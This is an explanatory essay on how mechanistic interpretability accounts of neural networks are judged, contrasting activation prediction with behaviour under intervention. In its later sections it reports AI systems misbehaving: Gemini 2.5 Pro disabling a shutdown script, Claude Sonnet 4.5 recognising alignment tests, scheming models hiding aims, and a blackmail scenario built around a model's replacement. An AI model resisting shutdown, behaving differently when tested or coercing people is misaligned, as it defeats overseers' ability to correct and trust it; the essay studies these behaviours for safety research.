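# Behavioural control versus neural predictivity as goals for mechanistic interpretability

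## The two standards and the terms they use

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network turns an input into an output. Engineers design the training procedure but not the resulting computation, so researchers have to work it out from the numbers inside the network. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe what a network learns as a kind of algorithm, a series of steps that transform internal values until they produce an output. A mechanistic account is a claimed description of those steps.

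Researchers disagree about whether a mechanistic account of a neural network must predict the network's internal values or its outputs. Under the output standard, the account must be right both when the network runs undisturbed and when somebody changes a value inside it. The first standard resembles neural predictivity, a neuroscience term for how well a model predicts recorded brain responses. One may call the second behavioural control, since an account that meets it lets people change the network's behaviour as they intend. Interpretability researchers mostly use other terms for this debate, such as faithfulness, or reconstruction versus replacement.

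### Layers, activations and outputs

A neural network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights set during training, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers computed between the input and the output are called activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. The last layer produces the output, which in a language model is a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

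Most current language models are transformers. A transformer layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network's state at any layer is therefore a sum of contributions from earlier parts. Researchers can then single out a contribution and alter it.

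Two small networks illustrate the dispute. Both take two numbers, a and b, and return 2(a+b). The add-first network adds the inputs and doubles the sum. The double-first network doubles each input and then adds the results. Given a=1 and b=3, both return 8, but the add-first network's intermediate value is 4, while the double-first network's are 2 and 6. Because 2(a+b) equals 2a+2b for all numbers, an observer who sees only inputs and outputs cannot tell which network is which.

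### Changing a value inside the network

An intervention is a deliberate change to an input or an internal value, with the aim of seeing what follows. To *ablate* an activation is to remove its contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs. To *patch* it is to overwrite it with another value, typically one from a run on a different input. To *steer* is to add to or change activations so that the output shifts in a chosen direction. Barez and colleagues write the effect of patching a set of parts S, on input x, as

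$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big)$$

Here f is the network, h̃ is the value the experimenter patches in, and M is a score computed from the output, such as how strongly the model favours the correct answer. Everything after the patched part runs as usual.

The table shows what the two toy networks return for a=1 and b=3 when an experimenter changes only the first intermediate value.

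| Change to the first intermediate value | Add-first network | Double-first network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Ablate (set to 0) | 0 | 6 |
| Set to 10 | 20 | 16 |
| Patch in the value from a run with a=2, b=5 | 14 | 10 |
| Steer (add 1) | 10 | 9 |

If M is the output, setting the value to 10 has an effect of −12 in one network and −8 in the other. Any of these changes distinguishes the two networks, which ordinary inputs cannot do.

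### Features and the models built from them

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a network in terms of neurons, so researchers look for features instead. A feature is a direction or unit in the network's activity that they take to represent one property of the input, such as being written in French. Barez and colleagues ask that a feature's activation both predict the property and be causally relevant to it, so their definition draws on both standards.

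A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active features at a time. In the notation of *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), it turns an activation vector h into a list of feature values z = σ(Uh + b), and then turns z into an approximation of h, ĥ = Dz + c. Here σ is a simple nonlinearity, and the matrices U and D and the offsets b and c are learned. The list z is much longer than h, but training pushes most of its entries to zero on any given input while it reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ.

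A transcoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it reads the input of a layer's MLP and predicts the MLP's output. It therefore approximates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder approximates a single state. Substituting transcoders for all the MLPs produces a replacement model, a copy of the network in which some of the original parts are replaced by more readable approximations. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built one for an 18-layer language model, using transcoders whose features read from one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They left the attention modules unchanged.

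### Reconstruction error and replacement error

There are two common ways to score such an approximation. Reconstruction error compares activations. It is the share of their variation that the approximation misses, also known as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_x \lVert h(x) - \hat h(x)\rVert^2}{\sum_x \lVert h(x) - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

where h̄ is the average activation. Suppose the intermediate value of the add-first network comes out as 2, 4, 6 and 8 on four inputs, and an approximation gives 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. The average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 9+1+1+9 = 20. The reconstruction error is 2/20, or 10%. An approximation that always guessed the average would score 100%, and a bad one can score worse than that.

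Replacement error compares outputs. One puts the approximation in place of the original part and measures how far the output probabilities move, usually by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\Vert\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln\frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

In the KL divergence, P is the original model's probabilities and Q is the altered model's. Suppose a language model is asked for 2(1+3) and gives the token "8" a probability of 0.8 and "6" a probability of 0.2. With the approximation in place, these become 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. It is zero only if the two sets of probabilities are identical. Here "8" is still the most likely token, so a cruder test that compares only the most likely tokens would show no error.

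The result also depends on how one runs the test. If one replaces several layers at once, each approximation can read either the clean values from the original model or values distorted by earlier approximations. One can also replace only one layer. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) notes that an approximation which exactly copied each MLP's computation would score about the same under all three procedures.

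The two scores can rank methods differently. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, an open-weight Google model, and zeroed the rest. At first this did badly on both measures, with a reconstruction error above 100%. They then trained a single linear correction to the remaining neurons. This brought replacement error below that of transcoders, but reconstruction error stayed well above theirs. Further corrections improved the reconstruction but did not bring the outputs closer to the original model's. Shabalin and Piotrowski infer that some of what transcoders capture does not affect behaviour. Shi and colleagues explain more generally that the scores can diverge because squared error weights a direction by how much it varies, which need not match how much the output depends on it.

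The comparison is not entirely fair, because the linear correction's training objective included KL divergence, while transcoders usually train on squared error alone. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* raises the same concern about its own comparison with transcoders, and retrains them on KL divergence to control for it.

### Two questions and four tests

Arguments about the two standards often conflate two questions. The first is whether to check an account against activations or outputs. The second is whether to check it while the network runs normally or after an intervention. The two choices are independent, so there are four kinds of test.

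| | In normal running | After an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| **Checked against activations** | Reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder or transcoder | Make the same change in the replacement model and the original, then compare later activations |
| **Checked against outputs** | Replacement error, with the approximation in place | Interchange intervention: copy an internal value from another run, then compare the output with the account's prediction |

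The columns overlap slightly, since putting an approximation into a network also changes the network. The right-hand column is for tests in which the experimenter chooses a value to alter and checks whether the account correctly predicts the effect.

Suppose somebody proposes "add, then double" as an account of the double-first network, and says that the network's first intermediate value is the sum. On a=1 and b=3, the account correctly predicts the output of 8, but it predicts a first value of 4 when the network's is 2. An interchange intervention also exposes the mistake. On a=2 and b=5 the account's sum is 7, so copying the first value from that run into the run on a=1 and b=3 should give 14, but the network returns 10. Researchers who repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs report the share of correct predictions as interchange intervention accuracy.

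The test in the top right cell detects a subtler error, in which an account predicts every activation in normal running but is wrong about how one activation depends on another. For example, an account might say that the double-first network doubles a to get 2, then adds 2(b−a) to that result to get 6. This account predicts both activations and the output correctly on every input, so it passes both tests in the left-hand column. But if we set the first value to 10, the account predicts that the second value will become 14, while in the network it stays at 6.

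Ameisen and colleagues ran tests of all four kinds:

- **Activations, normal running.** The largest set of transcoders for the 18-layer model had a reconstruction error of about 11.5%.
- **Outputs, normal running.** The replacement model's likeliest next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. They had limited these to prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which leaves out the easy cases.
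- **Outputs, after an intervention.** On the problem 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to work out the last digit and the rough size of the sum along separate paths. Suppressing the features for a final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the last digit now came from 9+9. Suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91, however, where the same reasoning would suggest 92.
- **Activations, after an intervention.** One layer after a change, its effects in the replacement and in the original pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). The mismatch grew considerably over later layers.

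For the last of these tests, they used a version of the replacement model with correction terms that make it reproduce every activation and output exactly on one chosen prompt. This model matches the original on that prompt by construction when nothing is changed, so only its response to changes can show whether it works the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call this kind of agreement mechanistic faithfulness, meaning the degree to which an account follows the network's own steps rather than other steps that give the same result.

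### What the dispute is about

"Faithfulness" is ambiguous on its own because researchers use it for both standards. Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, apply it to outputs. They count a circuit, meaning a subset of a network's parts and connections, as faithful if one can ablate everything outside it without changing performance on the task. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call this behavioural faithfulness and distinguish it from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the step-by-step explanation to match the steps inside the model. Shi and colleagues distinguish evidence that an approximation can stand in for the original, evidence that changing a feature changes behaviour through the claimed pathway, and evidence that an account predicts the internal and behavioural effects of changes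 it was never fitted to. They warn that showing the first does not establish the last.

Supporters of the two standards disagree about whether an account that gives the right outputs, both in normal running and after a stated set of interventions, must also predict the network's activations to count as an explanation. Those who hold the output standard say it need not, because the activity it fails to predict may make no difference to anything the network does. Supporters of the activation standard require these predictions because an account can reach the right outputs through the wrong steps.

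In this form, the output standard requires much more than matching inputs to outputs. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as controlling it. The definition does not require that knowledge to recover every activation. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) identifies a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic" that requires causal claims about a network's intermediate states. This sense excludes testing with input–output pairs, as well as merely describing activations or correlating them with inputs. Testing outputs after an internal intervention fits this sense. To pass such a test, an account has to identify what a particular activation carries and how later steps use it.

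The test is easier or harder to pass depending on which activations the account picks out. "Add, then double" failed on the double-first network when its sum had to correspond to the first intermediate value. If the sum instead corresponds to both intermediate values together, and we copy both (4 and 10) from the run on a=2 and b=5, the network returns 14, as the account predicts. Someone who holds the output standard can accept this as a correct but coarser description of the network, while someone who holds the activation standard will object that the network never computes a 4 when given 1 and 3.

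## The case for judging an explanation by behaviour under intervention

Some researchers who judge a mechanistic account by outputs start from a theory of causal explanation. Others have a practical aim, usually making AI systems safer, and judge an account by what people can do with it. The two groups use different tests but share several arguments against requiring an account to predict activations.

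### Causal abstraction

A simple algorithm and a large network have different parts, so comparing them requires a translation. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) provides one by treating both as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from other variables. In a network, the variables are the activations and the weights determine the rules. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a chosen value.

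A researcher then proposes an alignment. For each variable in the algorithm, the alignment picks out a group of activations and specifies which patterns of activity in that group correspond to which value of the variable. Activations outside every group drop out of the comparison. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, under this alignment, if

$$\tau(f_i) = g_{\omega(i)}$$

for every intervention i that the alignment covers, including changes to the input. Here f_i is the full set of activations in the network after the intervention, and τ translates them into values of the algorithm's variables. On the other side, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and g with that subscript is the set of values the algorithm then computes. In other words, changing the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the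 algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues give the example of a network that looks at two pairs of shapes and answers True if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then whether those two answers are the same. They set the weights of a small network by hand so that four neurons in its first hidden layer track one pair and four others track the other pair. With three shapes and four positions, there are 81 possible inputs. They confirmed with code that the equation holds for all of them, and that it also holds when the values of the neurons for one or both pairs are copied from runs on other inputs. Copying the values for both pairs gives 531,441 combinations.

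The algorithm is far simpler than this network. It has True and False where the network has real numbers, and it has no counterpart to the second layer of hidden neurons. It does not give those neurons' exact values on any input, but it correctly predicts how the answer changes under every swap.

In a trained network, the relevant information is rarely confined to separate neurons. When researchers trained the same kind of network on the shapes task, they could not tell from its weights whether it used the algorithm. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation of the activations, which lets researchers align a variable in the algorithm with a direction instead of a set of neurons. After a suitable rotation, the algorithm was also an abstraction of the trained network.

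### Interchange intervention accuracy

Nobody can check every intervention on a large model, so researchers sample them, usually with interchange interventions. Suppose we think a network computes a+b+c by first forming S=a+b and then adding c, and that a group of activations h holds S. We take a base input of (1, 2, 3), for which S is 3, and a source input of (4, 5, 6), for which S is 9. If we run the algorithm on the base input but set S to 9, it returns 9+3=12. We then run the network on the base input but overwrite h with its value from the source run. If the network also returns 12, the swap supports the account. If it still returns 6, the output does not depend on h.

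For a set D of base inputs x and source inputs x′, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), or the share of swaps that the algorithm predicts correctly, is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,\,x')\in D} \mathbf{1}\Big[f\big(x_{[h\leftarrow h(x')]}\big) = g\big(x_{[S\leftarrow S(x')]}\big)\Big]$$

where f and g now stand for the outputs alone, and the bracket counts 1 if they are equal and 0 if not.

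A single swap proves little, because the network would also return 12 here if h held b+c instead of a+b (5+6+1=12). Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* illustrates the same hypothesis with a base input of (1, 3, 5), which distinguishes these possibilities.

| What h holds | Output for base (1, 2, 3), source (4, 5, 6) | Output for base (1, 3, 5), source (4, 5, 6) |
|---|---|---|
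| a+b | 12 | 14 |
| b+c | 12 | 12 |
| a+c | 12 | 13 |
| a+b+c | 15 | 15 |
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 | 9 |

A high score therefore means little unless the swaps could have exposed a wrong account. If the base and source inputs are always the same, the swap changes nothing, and Geiger and colleagues note that IIA is then ordinary accuracy. An account could score perfectly without being right about anything inside the network. LIME, a popular method, fits a simple model to a network's outputs on inputs close to a given one. Geiger and colleagues similarly object that LIME gives the same explanation for any two networks that behave alike, however different their internal steps.

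Swaps are a stricter test than accuracy on ordinary inputs. Stanford AI Lab reports that models can have perfect ordinary accuracy but imperfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which means they solve the task differently from the proposed algorithm. Researchers can also use swaps in training to push the network towards the algorithm they want. In the example with a base input of (1, 3, 5), they would train the network to return 14 after the swap and to give the right answers to ordinary inputs.

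### What the score leaves out

The definition of causal abstraction is stricter than IIA, which compares only outputs. Because τ translates the network's whole state, the definition also requires the activations aligned with every intermediate variable to correspond to the right value after each intervention.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for a+b+c+d computes S=a+b, then T=S+c, then T+d, but the network computes s=a+b and t=a+b+c, both directly from the inputs, and returns t+d+(s−a−b). The bracketed term is zero when the network runs normally, so the network adds correctly. On (1, 2, 3, 4), s is 3, t is 6 and the output is 10. If we replace s with its value from a run on (4, 5, 6, 7), which is 9, the algorithm predicts that T will rise to 12 and the output to 16. The network does return 16, because the bracketed term is now 6, but t stays at 6, so the output matches the algorithm's prediction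 even though the intermediate value doesn't.

Copying t alone also gives the output that the algorithm predicts. This network would score 100% if researchers swapped one variable at a time, even though the algorithm requires t to depend on s and in the network it does not. Copying both values from the run on (4, 5, 6, 7) would reveal the mistake, because the algorithm would return 19 and the network 25. So output tests can detect a wrong intermediate step if researchers try the right combination of changes, but incompatible accounts can provably pass the same output tests.

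Even the full definition requires much less than predicting activations. It constrains only the activations that the alignment picks out, and it allows any pattern of activity that corresponds to the right value. Geiger and colleagues also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers can choose which interventions to count and how to measure the mismatch based on what they need the account for. They might require a perfect match on safety-critical inputs but not on others.

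### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes a piece of information in the network and checks whether this has the effect predicted by the explanation. In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a test that keeps the information that matters according to the explanation and randomises the rest. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before.

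If h holds a+b, as the account claims, then on the input (1, 2, 3) we can replace h with its value from a run on (0, 3, 8), which has the same a+b, and the network should still return 6. We can also replace any activation the account treats as irrelevant with its value on a completely random input. The full procedure works backwards from the output. For each part of the network the account mentions, it draws a random input that agrees with the original on the variable assigned to that part, then does the same for the parts that feed into it. By the end, the activations come from many different inputs. A large drop in performance means the procedure has destroyed information the network needed.

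Redwood Research applied this to a small transformer that decides whether a sequence of parentheses is balanced. Their account was that two attention heads (units of an attention module) check that the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and has as many opening as closing ones, and that a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes before its matching opening one. Each claim implies that certain activations are interchangeable, so a computer can derive the test from the account without further judgement by the researcher.

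Researchers draw replacement activations from other runs because setting an activation to zero or to its average can put the network in a state it never otherwise enters. Performance might then fall even if the activation carried no relevant information.

Geiger and colleagues observe that causal scrubbing uses the algorithm only to choose replacement inputs. Unlike interchange interventions, it never intervenes on the algorithm to predict a new output. Redwood Research acknowledges that the test therefore checks only whether an account groups inputs correctly, so some wrong accounts can pass. For example, claiming that h holds 100−(a+b) instead of a+b would produce the same groups, since two inputs agree on one whenever they agree on the other.

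A vague account also passes intervention tests more easily than a specific one. An account in which every activation depends on every detail of the input allows no replacements, so testing it cannot lower the network's performance. Redwood Research recommends starting with a broad account and making it more specific step by step, while checking how much performance remains.

### What the MIB benchmark rewards

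Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the *MIB* benchmark from output tests of this kind so that researchers could compare interpretability methods on the same models and tasks. It has one track for finding circuits and another for finding variables, and neither scores methods on how well they reconstruct activations.

In the circuit track, a method proposes circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of a network's connections up to all of them. The benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with values from a run on a contrasting input, and measures how much of the model's preference for the right answer survives. It then calculates two scores over all ten sizes:

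- **Circuit performance ratio** is higher the better the circuits perform, so it favours parts of the network that help with the task.
- **Circuit–model distance** is lower the more closely the circuits behave like the full model, so it also favours including parts that make the model do worse.

Mueller and colleagues separate a circuit's performance on a task from the distance between its behaviour and the full model's, because earlier work often called both faithfulness. They recommend measuring the distance when the goal is to explain the whole algorithm a model uses. A circuit that performs better than the model is a poor explanation of the model's mistakes.

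The variable track mostly uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For addition, the variable is whether a one is carried, as it is in 17+25 (because 7+5=12) but not in 30+47. If a method has correctly located this variable, copying its value from a run on 30+47 into a run on 17+25 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

No method came close to this for addition. Results for Gemma 2 2B were no better than chance, and the best result for Llama 3.1 8B was 66%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may have no such variable, or may represent it in a form that the methods could not find. A failed swap does not show which is true, because it tests both the proposed algorithm and its alignment with the model. The first is at least plausible, because Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to compute the last digit and rough size of a sum along separate paths.

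Results were better on multiple-choice questions, where the proposed algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves the letter at that position. The table gives the IIA for the position variable in Gemma 2 2B at each method's best layer.

| What the experimenters swapped | IIA |
|---|---|
| Directions learned by DAS | 96% |
| Selected neurons | 76% |
| The whole activation vector | 69% |
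| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 57% |

Across the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons. The comparison favours DAS, which trains its directions to do well on swaps, whereas a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about which variable researchers will look for. The variable track also leaves out every input that the model gets wrong, so a good score there is evidence only about how the model gets answers right.

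### Replacing Texas with California

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known test of this kind on a commercial language model. Anthropic researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have identified Texas as the state and then retrieved its capital, or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

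"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" used a replacement model with 30 million transcoder features to trace which features influenced which others. The researchers grouped related features by hand and labelled the groups. In the resulting diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". Because the diagram described the replacement model, the researchers treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the original model.

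Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features that promote naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital-naming features instead made it answer with words that were not capitals.

For the swap, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the corresponding California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento".

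Changing the intermediate "Texas" features made the model produce the capital of California, which is strong evidence against pure memorisation. If the model had only linked Dallas to Austin, this change would not be expected to have that effect. The result indicates that these features represent the state and that later steps use them to choose a capital. Lindsey and colleagues also fixed their labels and groups before measuring the effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results.

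It is less clear how much the model relies on this route without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found that the two-step reasoning exists alongside a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. The swap shows that the state features *can* determine the answer, but the shortcut may normally contribute too. The experimenters also chose how strongly to activate the new features, whereas a strict interchange intervention copies a value exactly as it occurred in another run. Some other swaps needed stronger activation, all of them using features that did not represent a US state.

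The example also does not show how often such accounts succeed. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They add that the published cases are successes and capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One correct prediction about Dallas supports the main path in the diagram, but it does not confirm every connection or show that the model answers other two-step questions the same way.

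### Judging interpretability by results on tasks

The practical version of the view is more about how researchers can tell whether they are making progress than about how to define an explanation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published by Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team in December 2025, explains why the team stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now starts from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI and picks a *proxy task*, something measurable on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. In one such task, some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others try to discover it.

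The team wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by "empirical payoffs on tasks, not approximation error". This view comes mostly from its work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The team found designs that reduced the error but could not tell how much the improvement mattered. Zero error would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for a sparse autoencoder to be useful.

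Results on proxy tasks were clearer. The team had predicted that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders also worked poorly for removing specific knowledge from models. But they were good for finding things researchers had not thought to look for, such as features for whether a model knows about a particular person or thing. Neel Nanda, speaking for the team in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, said he learned little from sparse autoencoders until he began asking what he could do with them.

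The Google DeepMind team's main example of success is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This model showed no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but it had become much better at recognising that they were tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran, and misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. They did this with a very incomplete understanding of the model's internals, and the team takes that as evidence that partial understanding can be enough.

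Researchers can meet the practical standard without looking inside a model. When Google DeepMind investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, it started by reading the model's written reasoning. This suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown had priority. The team added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown came first, and the model then always complied. The result supports this explanation of the behaviour, but in terms of causal abstraction it concerns only a link between input and output, not the internal steps. Google DeepMind accepts that its programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability and does not think the name matters.

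Others want to keep the existing standards and add practical results to them. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, a position paper, argues that researchers should evaluate work both by how well it explains models and by what the explanations enable people to do. Christopher Potts, a co-author of *Causal Abstraction*, takes a similar position in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He wants deeper theory and more work on problems people care about, and favours methods with a clear path from analysing a model to improving it.

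### Arguments for the output standard

One argument is that an explanation has to leave things out. Geiger and colleagues point out that we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, because we have its weights and the operations that use them. These facts predict every activation perfectly, but they do not show people how the network works. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) makes the same point about brains. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists think that even if scientists could record and alter every neuron at will, they would still be far from explaining thought.

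Leaving out detail can also make an explanation more accurate. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since this suggests that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Because it was red" is less specific but correctly predicts how the bird would respond to other targets.

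This argument shows that predicting every activation is not *sufficient* for an explanation, but it leaves open whether doing so is necessary and which details can be omitted. To settle those questions, supporters of the output standard need a further premise about what explanations are for. Geiger, Harding and Icard take theirs from the philosopher James Woodward. On his view, an explanation identifies what makes a difference to the thing explained, lets us answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different, and makes some control possible. An explanation of the output can therefore omit any activation that never changes the output when altered.

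A second argument is that people mostly care about what a model does. Stanford AI Lab's examples are whether a model treats all groups fairly and whether it is safe to deploy. Outputs are also easier to interpret than activations. Lindsey and colleagues consider an intervention's effect on the output their most important source of validation, partly because their procedure guarantees some of the predicted effects on internal features. Observing those guaranteed effects is therefore not evidence that the explanation is correct.

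However, people care about outputs in untested situations, which today's output tests may not cover. Potts says that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term. He would also invest in interpretability for the long term, because he expects behavioural tests to break down as the stakes rise and situations become more adversarial.

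Supporters also value output tests because an account can fail them. Google DeepMind's prediction about sparse autoencoders and unfamiliar data was wrong, so the team changed its plans. More recently, *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found that tools for reading activations did not help AI agents predict the results of changing a prompt. By contrast, a reconstruction error of 10% does not contradict any particular claim about how a network works. But a specific prediction about an activation can also fail, for example when an account gives the first value in a network as 4 and it is actually 2. The argument therefore supports preferring specific predictions to general error scores more than it supports preferring outputs to activations.

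### The risk of optimising for a proxy

Critics of the pragmatic programme object that researchers who aim for a high task score may stop learning how models work. Methods that use a model's internals usually take more effort than simple alternatives such as changing the prompt. If researchers judge both by the same score, they will keep whichever does better, even if it teaches them nothing about the model. Some critics add that major scientific discoveries, such as Newton's mechanics, seldom begin with a plan for their use.

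Google DeepMind accepts part of this. It warns that a lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie, and then miss real strategic deception. It also questions the Claude Sonnet 4.5 result, because the direction the researchers subtracted might have included concepts related to misalignment. The intervention could then have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. The team does not believe this happened, but the 8% figure alone is not enough to rule it out.

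It replies that researchers should keep checking whether a proxy still tracks the goal, and replace it when it does not. It also argues that a proxy task can test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who believes that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests can predict that removing this direction will make the model comply, and then try it. The team agrees that part of the field should pursue undirected research, but disagrees about how much. They suggest checking after about two weeks whether a line of exploration has led to anything testable.

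The reply works well for tasks like the refusal example, where success depends on a prediction about the model's mechanism. Such tasks are close to the tests that causal abstraction requires. The reply works less well when the task is only to change a behaviour, because people can succeed at that without knowing why their method works. Google DeepMind itself classifies the Claude Sonnet 4.5 work as using model internals for control rather than as interpretability.

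## The case for requiring an explanation to predict activations

People can change what a model does without learning why the change worked, and researchers who require an explanation to predict activations want to know why. Some argue from what a trained network is, and others from what engineers will need to know about future models. Since 2023, researchers have also built tools that score a written description by how well it predicts activations.

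### Explanatory faithfulness

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* contains the most explicit definition. An explanation is explanatorily faithful to a model, over a chosen set of inputs, to the extent that

$$s_i(x) \approx h_i(x) \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

where h with subscript i is the model's activation at layer i on input x, and s is the value the explanation gives for that layer. "Add, then double" is behaviourally faithful to both of the toy networks that return 2(a+b), because the outputs agree, but it is explanatorily faithful only to the add-first network.

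This definition assumes there is something definite for an explanation to match. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it the ur-explanation, the ideal explanation of a model's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. They contrast this with an older view of machine learning, in which a network is like an oracle that gives predictions without reasons. They argue that a network that does well on new data must have learned regularities in its training data. Regularities make data compressible. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long record of a pendulum's movements. The network's internal values are steps in a compressed account of this kind, so the researcher's task is to extract an explanation that already exists.

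Ayonrinde and Jaburi support this with the "no miracles" argument, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam used to defend scientific theories. If a theory keeps making accurate new predictions, it is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a miracle. They apply the argument to both the network and the researcher studying it. A network's success on new data is a reason to think its activations correspond to things in the world. A researcher's success in predicting those activations, layer by layer, is then a reason to think the researcher has found the network's own steps.

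The second application also requires interventions to confirm what the activations represent. The model must use the information, and patching it in from another input must make the model mistake one thing for another. So even here, predicting activations is only part of the evidence. The first application is also weaker than it looks, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models sometimes rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb. Researchers have also shown with toy models that a close match can mislead, because good reconstruction can hide a wrong mechanism.

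Taken literally, the definition also allows a useless explanation, because a complete record of the network's arithmetic matches every activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject such a record because it is neither compact nor illuminating, and supporters of the output standard reject it for much the same reason. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also let the required precision depend on the purpose, as Geiger and colleagues do.

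### Why the right outputs may not be enough

One behaviour can come from many mechanisms. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values. Each run gives the programmer a little information, and the picture they build from it may be wrong. A programmer who switches to a debugger can see the program's internal state and often discovers several false assumptions at once. Gao is thinking of cases such as scheming, in which a model hides other aims by behaving well. Such a model could behave exactly like one without those aims.

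Researchers who looked only at the output of the network that adds four numbers had to swap both intermediate values to expose the wrong account. If they had also read the second value, swapping the first would have been enough, because the second value should rise to 12 under the algorithm but stays at 6 in the network. Without any swap, the second value is 6 in both. The example therefore supports predicting activations after an intervention, but it does not support the idea that low reconstruction error in normal running is sufficient.

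An internal difference that has no effect on behaviour today may also matter on new inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that nobody can describe a model's behaviour on every possible input. A purely behavioural explanation must either leave out large parts of the input range or lump many inputs together, and either way it is a poor guide to unfamiliar situations. Their example is an AI that recommends a stock. Its past successes are some reason to trust it, but a weak one if the AI might be misleading the user for its own purposes. The user would do better to know the AI's reasons for the recommendation.

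Gao applies the same thought to safety methods. People who fix software by changing settings until it works don't know when it will break again. Artificial general intelligence will probably be very different from current models, so Gao wants to know why a safety method works, hoping that this knowledge will carry over or at least give some warning before the method fails.

Finally, people may want to know about the internal state itself. One Anthropic safety test checks whether a model resorts to blackmail after it learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. Two models might both decline, one because it would never blackmail anybody and the other because it recognises that the scenario is staged. Both pass, but only the first result is reassuring. Unlike the other two arguments, this one does not depend on the hidden difference ever showing up in a test of outputs.

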